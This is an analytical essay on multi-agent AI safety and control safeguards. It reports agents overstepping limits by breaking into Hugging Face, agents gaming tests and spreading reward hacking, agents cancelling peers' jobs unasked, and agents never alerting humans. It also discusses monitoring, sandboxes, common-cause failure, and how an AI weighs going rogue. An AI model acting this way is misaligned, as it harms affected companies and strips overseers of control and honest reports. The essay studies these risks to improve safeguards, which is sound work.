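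Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to form because the strongest models cost too much for most jobs, so companies will buy cheaper specialists and software that routes each task to the right one. This part of the argument is weaker now. When they wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours, whereas one general model can now do every step of the financial report. AGI may well appear in a single model first, but companies can combine strong models too, and tests of one model would still miss what a group of them can do.

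A patchwork AGI might go unnoticed at first, because there would be no new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve, across enough fields to count as general. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that groups complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also look for "intelligence cores", the paper's term for clusters of agents that stay in close contact. A patchwork AGI might emerge gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for dividing up work. It could even include people, if the agents set the goals and hired humans for narrow tasks.

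Tomašev and colleagues regard groups of weaker agents as a risk that people need to manage, so supporters of using such groups can't treat this paper as an endorsement. They do think a group might be "more governable" than a single AGI, because people can regulate transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a model.

They propose that agents deal with one another in insulated markets, cut off from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check any output before it affected the real world. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a risky task, it would deposit a bond, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop activity that grew suspiciously fast.

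An insulated market is a sandbox for a whole economy, so it has the usual conflict between safety and usefulness. The paper acknowledges this, and that human checks may become impossible at high volumes. The bonds and fees are more original. They should work fairly well on companies, which don't want to lose money, but it is less clear that they would deter agents from cooperating outside the market.

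### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most impressive thing a group of agents has done is solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

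The agents did the mathematics, with OpenAI's staff deciding where to direct the effort. The staff divided the agents into groups and let them communicate within each group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, so the staff moved more agents onto Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later the staff used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others.

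At 88 hours each, 10,000 agents do 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years at the same speed. The group therefore saved a great deal of time, but OpenAI reports no comparison with a single agent given the same total computing power, so it is less clear whether the group did anything that one agent could never have done. The agents also ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The result is strong evidence that capable agents can combine their work on a huge scale, but it tells us little about what 10,000 agents that are bad at mathematics could do.

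The speed of such a group is a safety problem in itself. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while they worked on Navier–Stokes. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take a person 7,500 hours, or nearly four working years. People who supervise a group this large have to rely on AI systems to do most of the reading, so it is important to know whether agents will check one another honestly.

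### Cooperation in the July incident

Unlike the mathematicians OpenAI organized, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no organizer. Greenblatt and two investigators from METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part.

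Some agents looked for security flaws, others searched for passwords, and a few coordinated the rest. One agent running out of computing budget passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget, and the second agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents also developed rules for claiming jobs, asking others to wait, and vetoing plans. Greenblatt concludes that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a long time. If so, this case is better evidence than the Navier–Stokes proof that a group can achieve more than any of its members could alone.

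Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. They devised experiments to learn about the scoring, some of which were likely to ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered, as did agents that believed they had already spoiled their chances. Other agents sometimes pressured reluctant volunteers. One agent hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget, then agreed.

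Drexler's idea of rewarding critics that expose errors assumes that an agent will prefer the reward to helping its peers, but an agent that gives up its own score for the group might not. However, many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, so the incident doesn't show how they would have responded to a generous reward.

OpenAI had taken hardly any of Drexler's precautions, so the incident was also not a fair test of them. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, they had found a shared memory, and nobody was rewarding them for reporting misconduct. OpenAI had trained models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes the habit carried over to tasks where agents were supposed to work alone. The incident is better evidence of how similar agents behave by default than of how agents would behave in a group designed to prevent collusion.

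The group was not especially well run. Agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and accidentally impersonated one another. They also spent days trying to fool a scoring system that was simpler than they believed and would have accepted answers they already had. Greenblatt and the METR investigators used AI agents to read most of the records, and warn that this may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

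### The agents that refused

A few agents refused to take part in some or all of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some that read about it on the message board, called it unethical and left. Greenblatt describes one that stayed out because it judged the activity malicious, and another that kept using stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the plan as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it.

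But none of the agents alerted a human. Greenblatt searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anybody. Drexler relies on a single honest critic, which needs to have somebody to tell and be disposed to tell them. A developer can easily provide a reporting channel, but getting agents to use it may take more work, since those in the July incident did not look for one.

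Objections could also be short-lived. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover attacking an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Agents like these would make poor reviewers, because the system under review could tell them to approve its work.

### How cheating spreads

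The July incident had many possible causes, so it is hard to tell which mattered. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) isolated one of them by changing what agents could see of their teammates' work. He ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting code that failed or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

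The results below are all for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| No teammates' work, but a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled as accepted | 94% |
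| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The last row is the most important for mutual checking. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw the rejected cheats then cheated themselves. A reviewer this good would presumably catch most of the copies too, so the finished work might still be sound. But each copy is another chance for the reviewer to approve a cheat by mistake. At the same error rate, it would approve about six cheats in 1,000, and nearly every agent copies a cheat that has been approved.

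Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. When the record showed a cheat without a label, a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule held cheating to 20%. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning. In another experiment with unlabeled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings. A developer could therefore get a lot of protection by letting agents raise objections before anything is approved.

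Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

Copying can't explain all of the cheating. In the first round, 11% of the agents free to choose cheated, though at most six of them, about 3%, had seen the planted cheat. Vaid found another cause in a separate experiment, where 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. The spread also depended on the task, since no agent cheated in the networks that worked on a second problem.

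The choice of model made an even bigger difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. So a developer would have to test its own model in a group like the one it plans to use.

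### When no agent is responsible for safety

Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule, but a team can also produce a dangerous result when every member does its assigned job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

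The researchers wanted the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but these goals conflicted. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide whether to miss more cases or overspend.

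With Claude Mythos Preview, the team chose to miss far more sepsis cases than the single agent did, and the share it caught was about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but five points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or even from how a team behaved on another task.

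Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to the others. The programmers mostly kept to their own parts of the code. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task. The explanation fit the news task less well.

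The researchers tried several obvious remedies that did not reliably help. They had agents review each other's work, told reviewers to concentrate on safety, opened a group chat, and told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The best remedy was to appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This usually made the team about as safe as the single agent.

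The remedy removes a supposed advantage of a group, that no agent sees or controls the whole plan. A safety lead has to see all of it and be able to change any part, so a misaligned lead could do much more damage than a misaligned programmer. A developer could let the lead inspect everything but require a person to approve its changes, although this would slow the team down. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

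### Agents that serve different people

Companies and individuals will often have separate agents that share a budget, a calendar or a computer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such groups with a single coordinator that served everybody, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The groups did worse in all four settings.

In one setting, four to 16 agents, each working for a different researcher, competed for a limited computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents completed 30% of the most valuable work possible, while a single coordinator completed 64%. When the teams could not communicate, they completed 7%. Many agents in the larger teams never did anything. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, so the number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or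 cut back their peers' jobs without asking, on average four to seven times per run.

Communication was not always enough. In another setting, personal assistants shared a food order or a booking, and one user made a special request. Another user's agent often placed the order before reading the message about it. When the researchers blocked purchases until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honored the request in 73% of the cases they had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran those cases without the block. In a fully booked clinic, clearer rules about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Many of these failures therefore look fixable once someone has found the cause.

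Copies of one model can also waste resources by thinking alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that chose between services with limited capacity. They left less capacity unused when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. Giving agents different random numbers is an easy way to make them act differently, but it can't give a reviewer knowledge that its copies lack.

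*Worse Together* does not show that groups of agents are too disorganized to be dangerous, because its agents served people with competing wishes, while those in the July incident mostly had the same goal. The type of work also matters. Paliskara and colleagues cite earlier findings that a single agent often does as well as a team of identical agents, and that coordination makes agents less accurate on tasks where each step depends on the last. Groups should do best when many agents can search at once and only one needs to succeed. Proving a theorem can be like this, and so can finding a way into a computer system.

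### Testing agents that really are weak

Most of this evidence concerns frontier models, so it bears more directly on whether agents act independently and check one another than on whether a group is safe because its members are weak. The agents in the July incident were strong enough to find unknown security flaws, and those that solved Navier–Stokes ran on one of the best models for mathematics. Vaid also tested two small models, with about eight billion parameters each, and both cheated more after seeing a cheat accepted. But each gave only a single reply to a prompt, while the larger models worked as agents with tools.

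Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, cited by Srinivasan and colleagues, found that people can combine two individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither does reliably by itself. This suggests that testing each model separately is not enough. It doesn't show how much a thousand weak agents could accomplish without a person directing them.

Researchers could measure this directly by giving weak models a set of difficult but harmless tasks, such as mathematical problems or finding planted flaws in a copy of a program. They would confirm that a single weak agent almost never succeeds, then try groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A single strong agent would attempt the same tasks for comparison.

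The researchers would also need to separate the effect of cooperation from the effect of making many attempts. If a weak agent has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, 3,000 agents working independently have a 95% chance that at least one will solve it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). So the agents in some groups should work alone and the agents in others should share their results, with the same total computing power for each group. Any advantage of the groups that share results would come from cooperation. The researchers could then vary whether the agents are copies of one model, and whether a stronger agent divides up the work.

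If adding more weak agents stopped improving the group's success well below the level of the strong agent, keeping each agent weak would be a real safeguard. If success kept rising as agents were added, developers would also have to limit how many agents they run and how freely those agents communicate. If it rose only with a strong agent in charge, developers would most need to restrict that coordinator.

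A second test could examine whether agents check one another. Researchers would plant a serious flaw in a group's work, give every agent a simple way to alert a person, and reward accurate reports. They would compare reviewers that are copies of the same model as the other agents with reviewers from different developers, including some much weaker than the agents they check. The July agents had no obvious way to report and no reward for doing so. If agents stayed silent even with both, developers would have little reason to rely on them to expose one another.

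## Do several imperfect safeguards make the risk low enough?

Narrow training, sandboxes and mutual checking all fail some of the time. A developer can use several safeguards together and count on them not to fail all at once, as carmakers do with brakes, seat belts and airbags. People who take this middle position want to contain systems somewhat weaker than a superintelligence for a few years, until researchers know how to build AI whose aims people can trust. They don't expect the safeguards to contain a superintelligence forever.

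### Carlsmith on limiting an AI's options

Joe Carlsmith makes a careful case for this in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. He considers a system whose aims conflict with those of its developers. It can cooperate, or it can "go rogue" and seek power that nobody gave it, and it will do whichever looks better by its own standards. Developers can change the system's aims or its options, which is close to Bostrom's division between motivation selection and capability control. Changing its options includes making cooperation more attractive and making a rogue attempt less likely to succeed.

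An imperfect safeguard could therefore be enough to deter a system. Suppose the system values seizing its developer's computers at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and cooperating at 10. It will make the attempt only if it puts its chance of success above 10%. Safeguards that lower this chance from 30% to 5% would deter it, even though an attempt could still succeed. If the developer raises the value of cooperating to 20, safeguards that leave a 15% chance of success would be enough to deter it.

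However, deterrence works only on a system that judges its prospects sensibly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took large risks to satisfy a scoring rule that OpenAI wasn't using. Rewarding cooperation is also difficult, because people may not know what the system wants, the system may not believe their offer, and a system strong enough to take everything has little reason to accept a share. Carlsmith is most hopeful about rewarding weaker systems. He is very wary of threatening AI systems, partly on moral grounds and partly because a world full of threats could go terribly wrong.

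He thinks the main obstacle is that an advanced system might use strategies that people couldn't have thought of, or couldn't recognize as dangerous until it was too late. Limiting the system's abilities can't fully solve this, because a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at nearly everything. Blocking such strategies probably takes superhuman work.

Some skeptics go further and claim that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent. If they are right, the two agents could take over together, and Yudkowsky expects such systems to cooperate. Carlsmith's claim is weaker, because he thinks people might get the superhuman work from a combination of narrower or less independent systems. The work could even be slow and expensive if people needed it only occasionally. But he considers it "extremely dicey" to rely for this work on systems that might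 themselves be misaligned.

I think the weaker claim is the more plausible one for software, where a narrow program can be superhuman at finding flaws without having goals about who controls the computers. It is less convincing for defending a whole society, which also requires knowledge of biology, politics and human weakness.

Carlsmith places his hopes in systems that are too weak to overcome the safeguards around them but strong enough to speed up safety research. Developers would confine these systems, use their work to learn how to shape the aims of the next generation, and then depend less on confinement. He writes that heavy reliance on limiting an AI's options "should be temporary", and that people likely need a mature science of AI motivation by the time they build a full superintelligence.

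The middle range may be narrower than it sounds, because a system can be well below superintelligence overall and still exceed people in the skill needed to escape its sandbox. Carlsmith expects AI abilities to be uneven, and the July agents' abilities were. They found security flaws that no person had reported, yet they misunderstood their own test.

### When safeguards share a weakness

Several imperfect safeguards together can let through far fewer harmful attempts than any one of them alone. All the inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real AI company. Suppose a developer relies on safety training, a sandbox and monitoring, and each fails to stop one harmful attempt in ten. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1³).

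Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three at once. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, as when a flood reaches both the main pump and the backup. The shared cause arises in 5% of attempts, so all three safeguards fail together about 5% of the time. That is 50 times the earlier figure, although each safeguard is as reliable as before.

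More generally, if each safeguard fails with probability *p*, and a share *β* of its failures comes from the common cause, all three fail together with a probability of about *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)³. With *p* at 10%, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all three safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% |

Even a 1% share doubles the risk. If the share is 50%, adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness leaves the risk at about 5%. Making every safeguard twice as reliable lowers it to 2.5%, while cutting the share from 50% to 10% lowers it to 1.1%. In this example the developer should spend its money on making the safeguards different from one another. This matters even more if the system actively looks for a way out, because finding one shared weakness would get it past all of them.

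A developer also runs its systems many times. Suppose, pessimistically, that every run includes one harmful attempt and that a disaster follows whenever all the safeguards fail together. A 0.1% risk per run then gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 independent runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At 5% per run, the chance is about the same after 20 runs. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 runs, the developer would need a risk of about one in 100,000 per run, which takes five independent safeguards of this quality.

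Runs are not fully independent either, but this dependence lowers the total risk. If the 0.1% is the chance that the design has a fatal flaw, and such a flaw would cause a disaster on the first run, then 1,000 runs are no riskier than one. A real company's total risk would lie between 0.1% and 63%, closer to 63% if the danger comes from circumstances that vary between runs and closer to 0.1% if it comes from the design.

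The best argument for a time limit is that risk adds up over repeated runs. With the same 0.1% risk per independent run, 50 runs carry a total risk of about 5%. The limit matters even more if Cappelen and colleagues are right that later failures do more damage.

### The safeguards that were off in July 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tried safeguards that it already had but had not used in the test. The results offer a rough check on the middle position. OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

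These findings are encouraging, but when there are many agents, an attempted attack can remain very likely even after a 100-fold reduction in each agent's chance of trying. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 50% chance of attempting an attack, and the safeguard reduces this to 0.5%. The expected number of attackers falls from 600 to six, but the chance that at least one agent tries is still 99.8% (1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰). Six attackers would presumably work more slowly than 600 and give staff more time to notice, but one agent could still find a way through and tell the others.

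The monitoring result also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's ability to catch this type of behavior. The next incident may look different. Even an alert might not have been enough, since staff had let the cybersecurity test continue after an alert in June.

Both safeguards had the same weakness, because people had to decide to switch them on. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on the model because OpenAI had underestimated it. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do. A wrong estimate of a model's abilities can therefore remove several safeguards at once, even if they are technically different. The shared package service was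 a more ordinary common cause of failure, since it gave the agents both a way to communicate and a route to the internet.

OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. Constantin says the monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing power and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible change because the work no longer continues if staff remain unsure whether such an alarm is false.

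In November, OpenAI described its layers of safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Nihon Jiji Shimbun news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). For research work, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

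If an alert and a human decision each take the full 30 minutes, the agents have about an hour. In July that would have left most of a day to spare. But 1,200 agents working for an hour do as much as one agent working for 50 days, so an attack that needed less preparation might be over before anyone gave the instruction.

What happened in July is fairly good evidence that several layers of safeguards would have reduced the harm, but it gives little reason to expect that a company will have all of them running when it needs them.

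### What companies count as low enough

*Residual risk* is the risk left after a developer has applied all its safeguards. The leading companies use words rather than numbers to describe how much of it they will accept, and they mostly decide for themselves whether the risk is that low.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the sections on safeguards because they generally don't specify how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work. Without a required level of confidence, reasonable people could look at the same tests and disagree about whether OpenAI had met its standard.

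OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, which it thought no longer fit the systems it was building. It was still using the existing thresholds on September 1, when *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, a model at this level can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for the model's release.

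According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to satisfy Californian and European law. It covers the models OpenAI releases but only some internal use. OpenAI never meant to release the model that drove the July attack, so rules that focus on released products can miss the stage when a new system is least understood.

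The research organization GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specified the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle.

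Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, is organized around a safety roadmap and Risk Reports and provides for outside review. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint Anthropic directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the Trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. A reviewer can expose a weak argument even if the policy sets no fixed limit on risk, but this is a weaker check than the power to stop a training run.

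In Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) write that "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented". Read literally, this standard would rule out most powerful systems. In practice, the company plans to train models to pursue the right goals, and to use monitoring and computer security to limit the damage if the training fails. If a model reached an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council would review and approve the company's response plan, according to a passage of its framework quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*.

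Competitors can affect the standard too. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" and separates its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans.

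OpenAI's clause applies the second meaning of "acceptable", which compares a risk with what would happen anyway. Its conditions make it hard to invoke casually. But if several companies adopted similar clauses, one reckless release could weaken all their safeguards at once, causing a common-cause failure across the industry.

### Evidence that the remaining risk is low

Other industries use *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as organized, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reward-based frontier training run.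 The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it doesn't claim to have reached that standard.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, describes several useful checks in OpenAI's guidelines. Someone from another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the training run. Training stops automatically if an important alert goes unanswered for too long. These measures should make it harder for one optimistic team to approve its own work. But the reviewers all work for the same company and feel the same commercial pressure, so their vetoes provide less protection than the same number of independent vetoes would.

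It is also uncertain how well the method suits advanced AI. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and listing the conditions in which it will operate. They usually consider harm from intended use, not from deliberate attacks. Each of these steps is harder with an agent. Someone who drew the boundary around a single OpenAI sandbox would have left out the package service, and nobody can list every condition an agent may meet on the internet or create for itself.

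A convincing case would therefore start with the whole environment, including shared services, staff and other agents. It would include a limit on risk, set before the tests began, for a specified number of runs and length of time.

The developer would then need to test whether its safeguards fail independently. Suppose testers make 1,000 harmful attempts in an isolated copy of the environment, and 100 get past the sandbox. If the monitor misses 10% of attempts and its failures are independent of the sandbox's, it should miss about ten of those 100. If half of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, it will miss a little over 50. Separate tests of the sandbox and the monitor would give the same results in both cases. To be fairly confident that all the safeguards fail together less than once in 1,000 attempts, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a joint failure.

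Some tests are too dangerous to run from beginning to end. Carlsmith suggests that if an escape would take five steps, testers could try each step separately and make sure that no single success opened a way out. This can reveal a weak step, but it can't rule out a route that the testers didn't imagine.

The developer would also have to show that the safeguards were on. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful attempts in the work it checks, but checks only 80% of the work, catches 72% of all attempts if they are spread evenly. Complete records would reveal such gaps, and unannounced drills would show how long staff take to stop a run. Auditors should see the drill results and all the records, including those of runs the company considered too minor to monitor.

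The evidence would no longer be valid when the developer trained a stronger model, connected a new service or discovered a flaw that undermined the argument. OpenAI's guidelines require a plan for pausing every affected run if such a flaw is discovered. Resuming should require new evidence that the repair worked, which OpenAI lacked when it restarted its tests on July 7.

A developer who defends the safeguards as temporary should specify when they stop being enough. It could limit the total risk for the whole period to 1%, which would allow about 100 runs at 0.01% each. It would also have to show that alignment research was catching up, for example by testing each new generation of models in isolation without the outer safeguards. If each generation attempted harm less often than the last, and outside investigators found that this wasn't just because the models recognized the tests, the developer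 would have a reason to continue. If the rate stayed level while the models became more capable, the developer would have to stop at the limit it had set.

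## Why developers may judge the risk acceptable, and whether they keep the restrictions

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice in 2026, and both times it decided for itself when the repaired safeguards were good enough to restart. A critic may suspect that a company with so much money at stake will always find its safeguards good enough. Sincere people can also be too confident in a restriction, and there were several examples of this in 2026.

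### How a sincere developer can be wrong

The people who decide whether to continue may not receive all the relevant information. OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not know that agents had turned the package service into a message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. The leaders closed the security holes they knew about, and the company restarted its tests. They could have honestly believed that these fixes were enough.

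Developers may also judge a training run safe because they rely on an assumption that turns out to be false. On September 20, an agent in training that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model had no way onto the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it found one, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

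The company also grades its own results. Before redeploying a model that had misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company rated all the missed cases low-severity. In one of them, the model tried and failed to access other employees' computers. An evaluator with no stake in redeploying the model might have rated that case more severe.

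These are documented facts about what OpenAI knew, assumed and did. Commercial pressure probably influenced those judgments to some extent, but that is an inference and much harder to establish. The case for outside checks doesn't depend on it.

### The reasons developers give

The most common reason for going ahead is that rivals will build the system anyway. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies in July 2026, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts say a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and officials also fear losing the lead to China.

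The fear is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether a restriction works, and it would justify a weak sandbox as readily as a strong one. A developer who uses this argument needs to estimate what would happen if it held back, because that is the outcome it is comparing its own risk with. If a rival would build a similar system a year later, going ahead takes away a year that everyone could have used to prepare. The argument is much stronger if the rival would build it next week with no safeguards.

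Developers may also judge the risk acceptable because they think careful developers should be in the lead. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls the company's work a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. This reason does depend on keeping the restrictions, because a developer that drops them is no longer careful. But several developers may each believe they are the most careful, and at most one of them can be right.

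A lead also improves safety only if the developer is willing to slow down and lose some of it. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival can pause for three months without falling behind, but it then has no lead left for the next problem. A company that believes it ought to stay ahead therefore has a reason not to pause.

Developers also say they have to build dangerous models to learn how to make them safe. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could help solve alignment, secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. The company admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, and that it can't assume safety work will keep pace. In the July test, too, OpenAI was trying to find out which safeguards its models would need before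 release.

This is a good reason to study a model in confinement, because experiments on weaker models may not reveal how a stronger one behaves, but it is a poor reason to sell the model. It also gives developers no point at which to stop, since every new generation creates something new to study.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer were careful and well-meaning, a group of them would go ahead too often. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine several people who can each carry out a project that affects everyone. Each estimates the project's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The project happens if even one person goes ahead, so whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate.

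Suppose a project's true value is −1, so it does more harm than good. Each developer's estimate has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%.

| Developers able to go ahead alone | Chance that at least one does |
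|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

In this example, a developer that goes ahead has overestimated the project's value by about 1.5 on average. It can be sincere and as competent as the others and still have made the largest error. Its confidence that a restriction is enough is therefore weak evidence that it is, especially if other developers examined a similar plan and declined.

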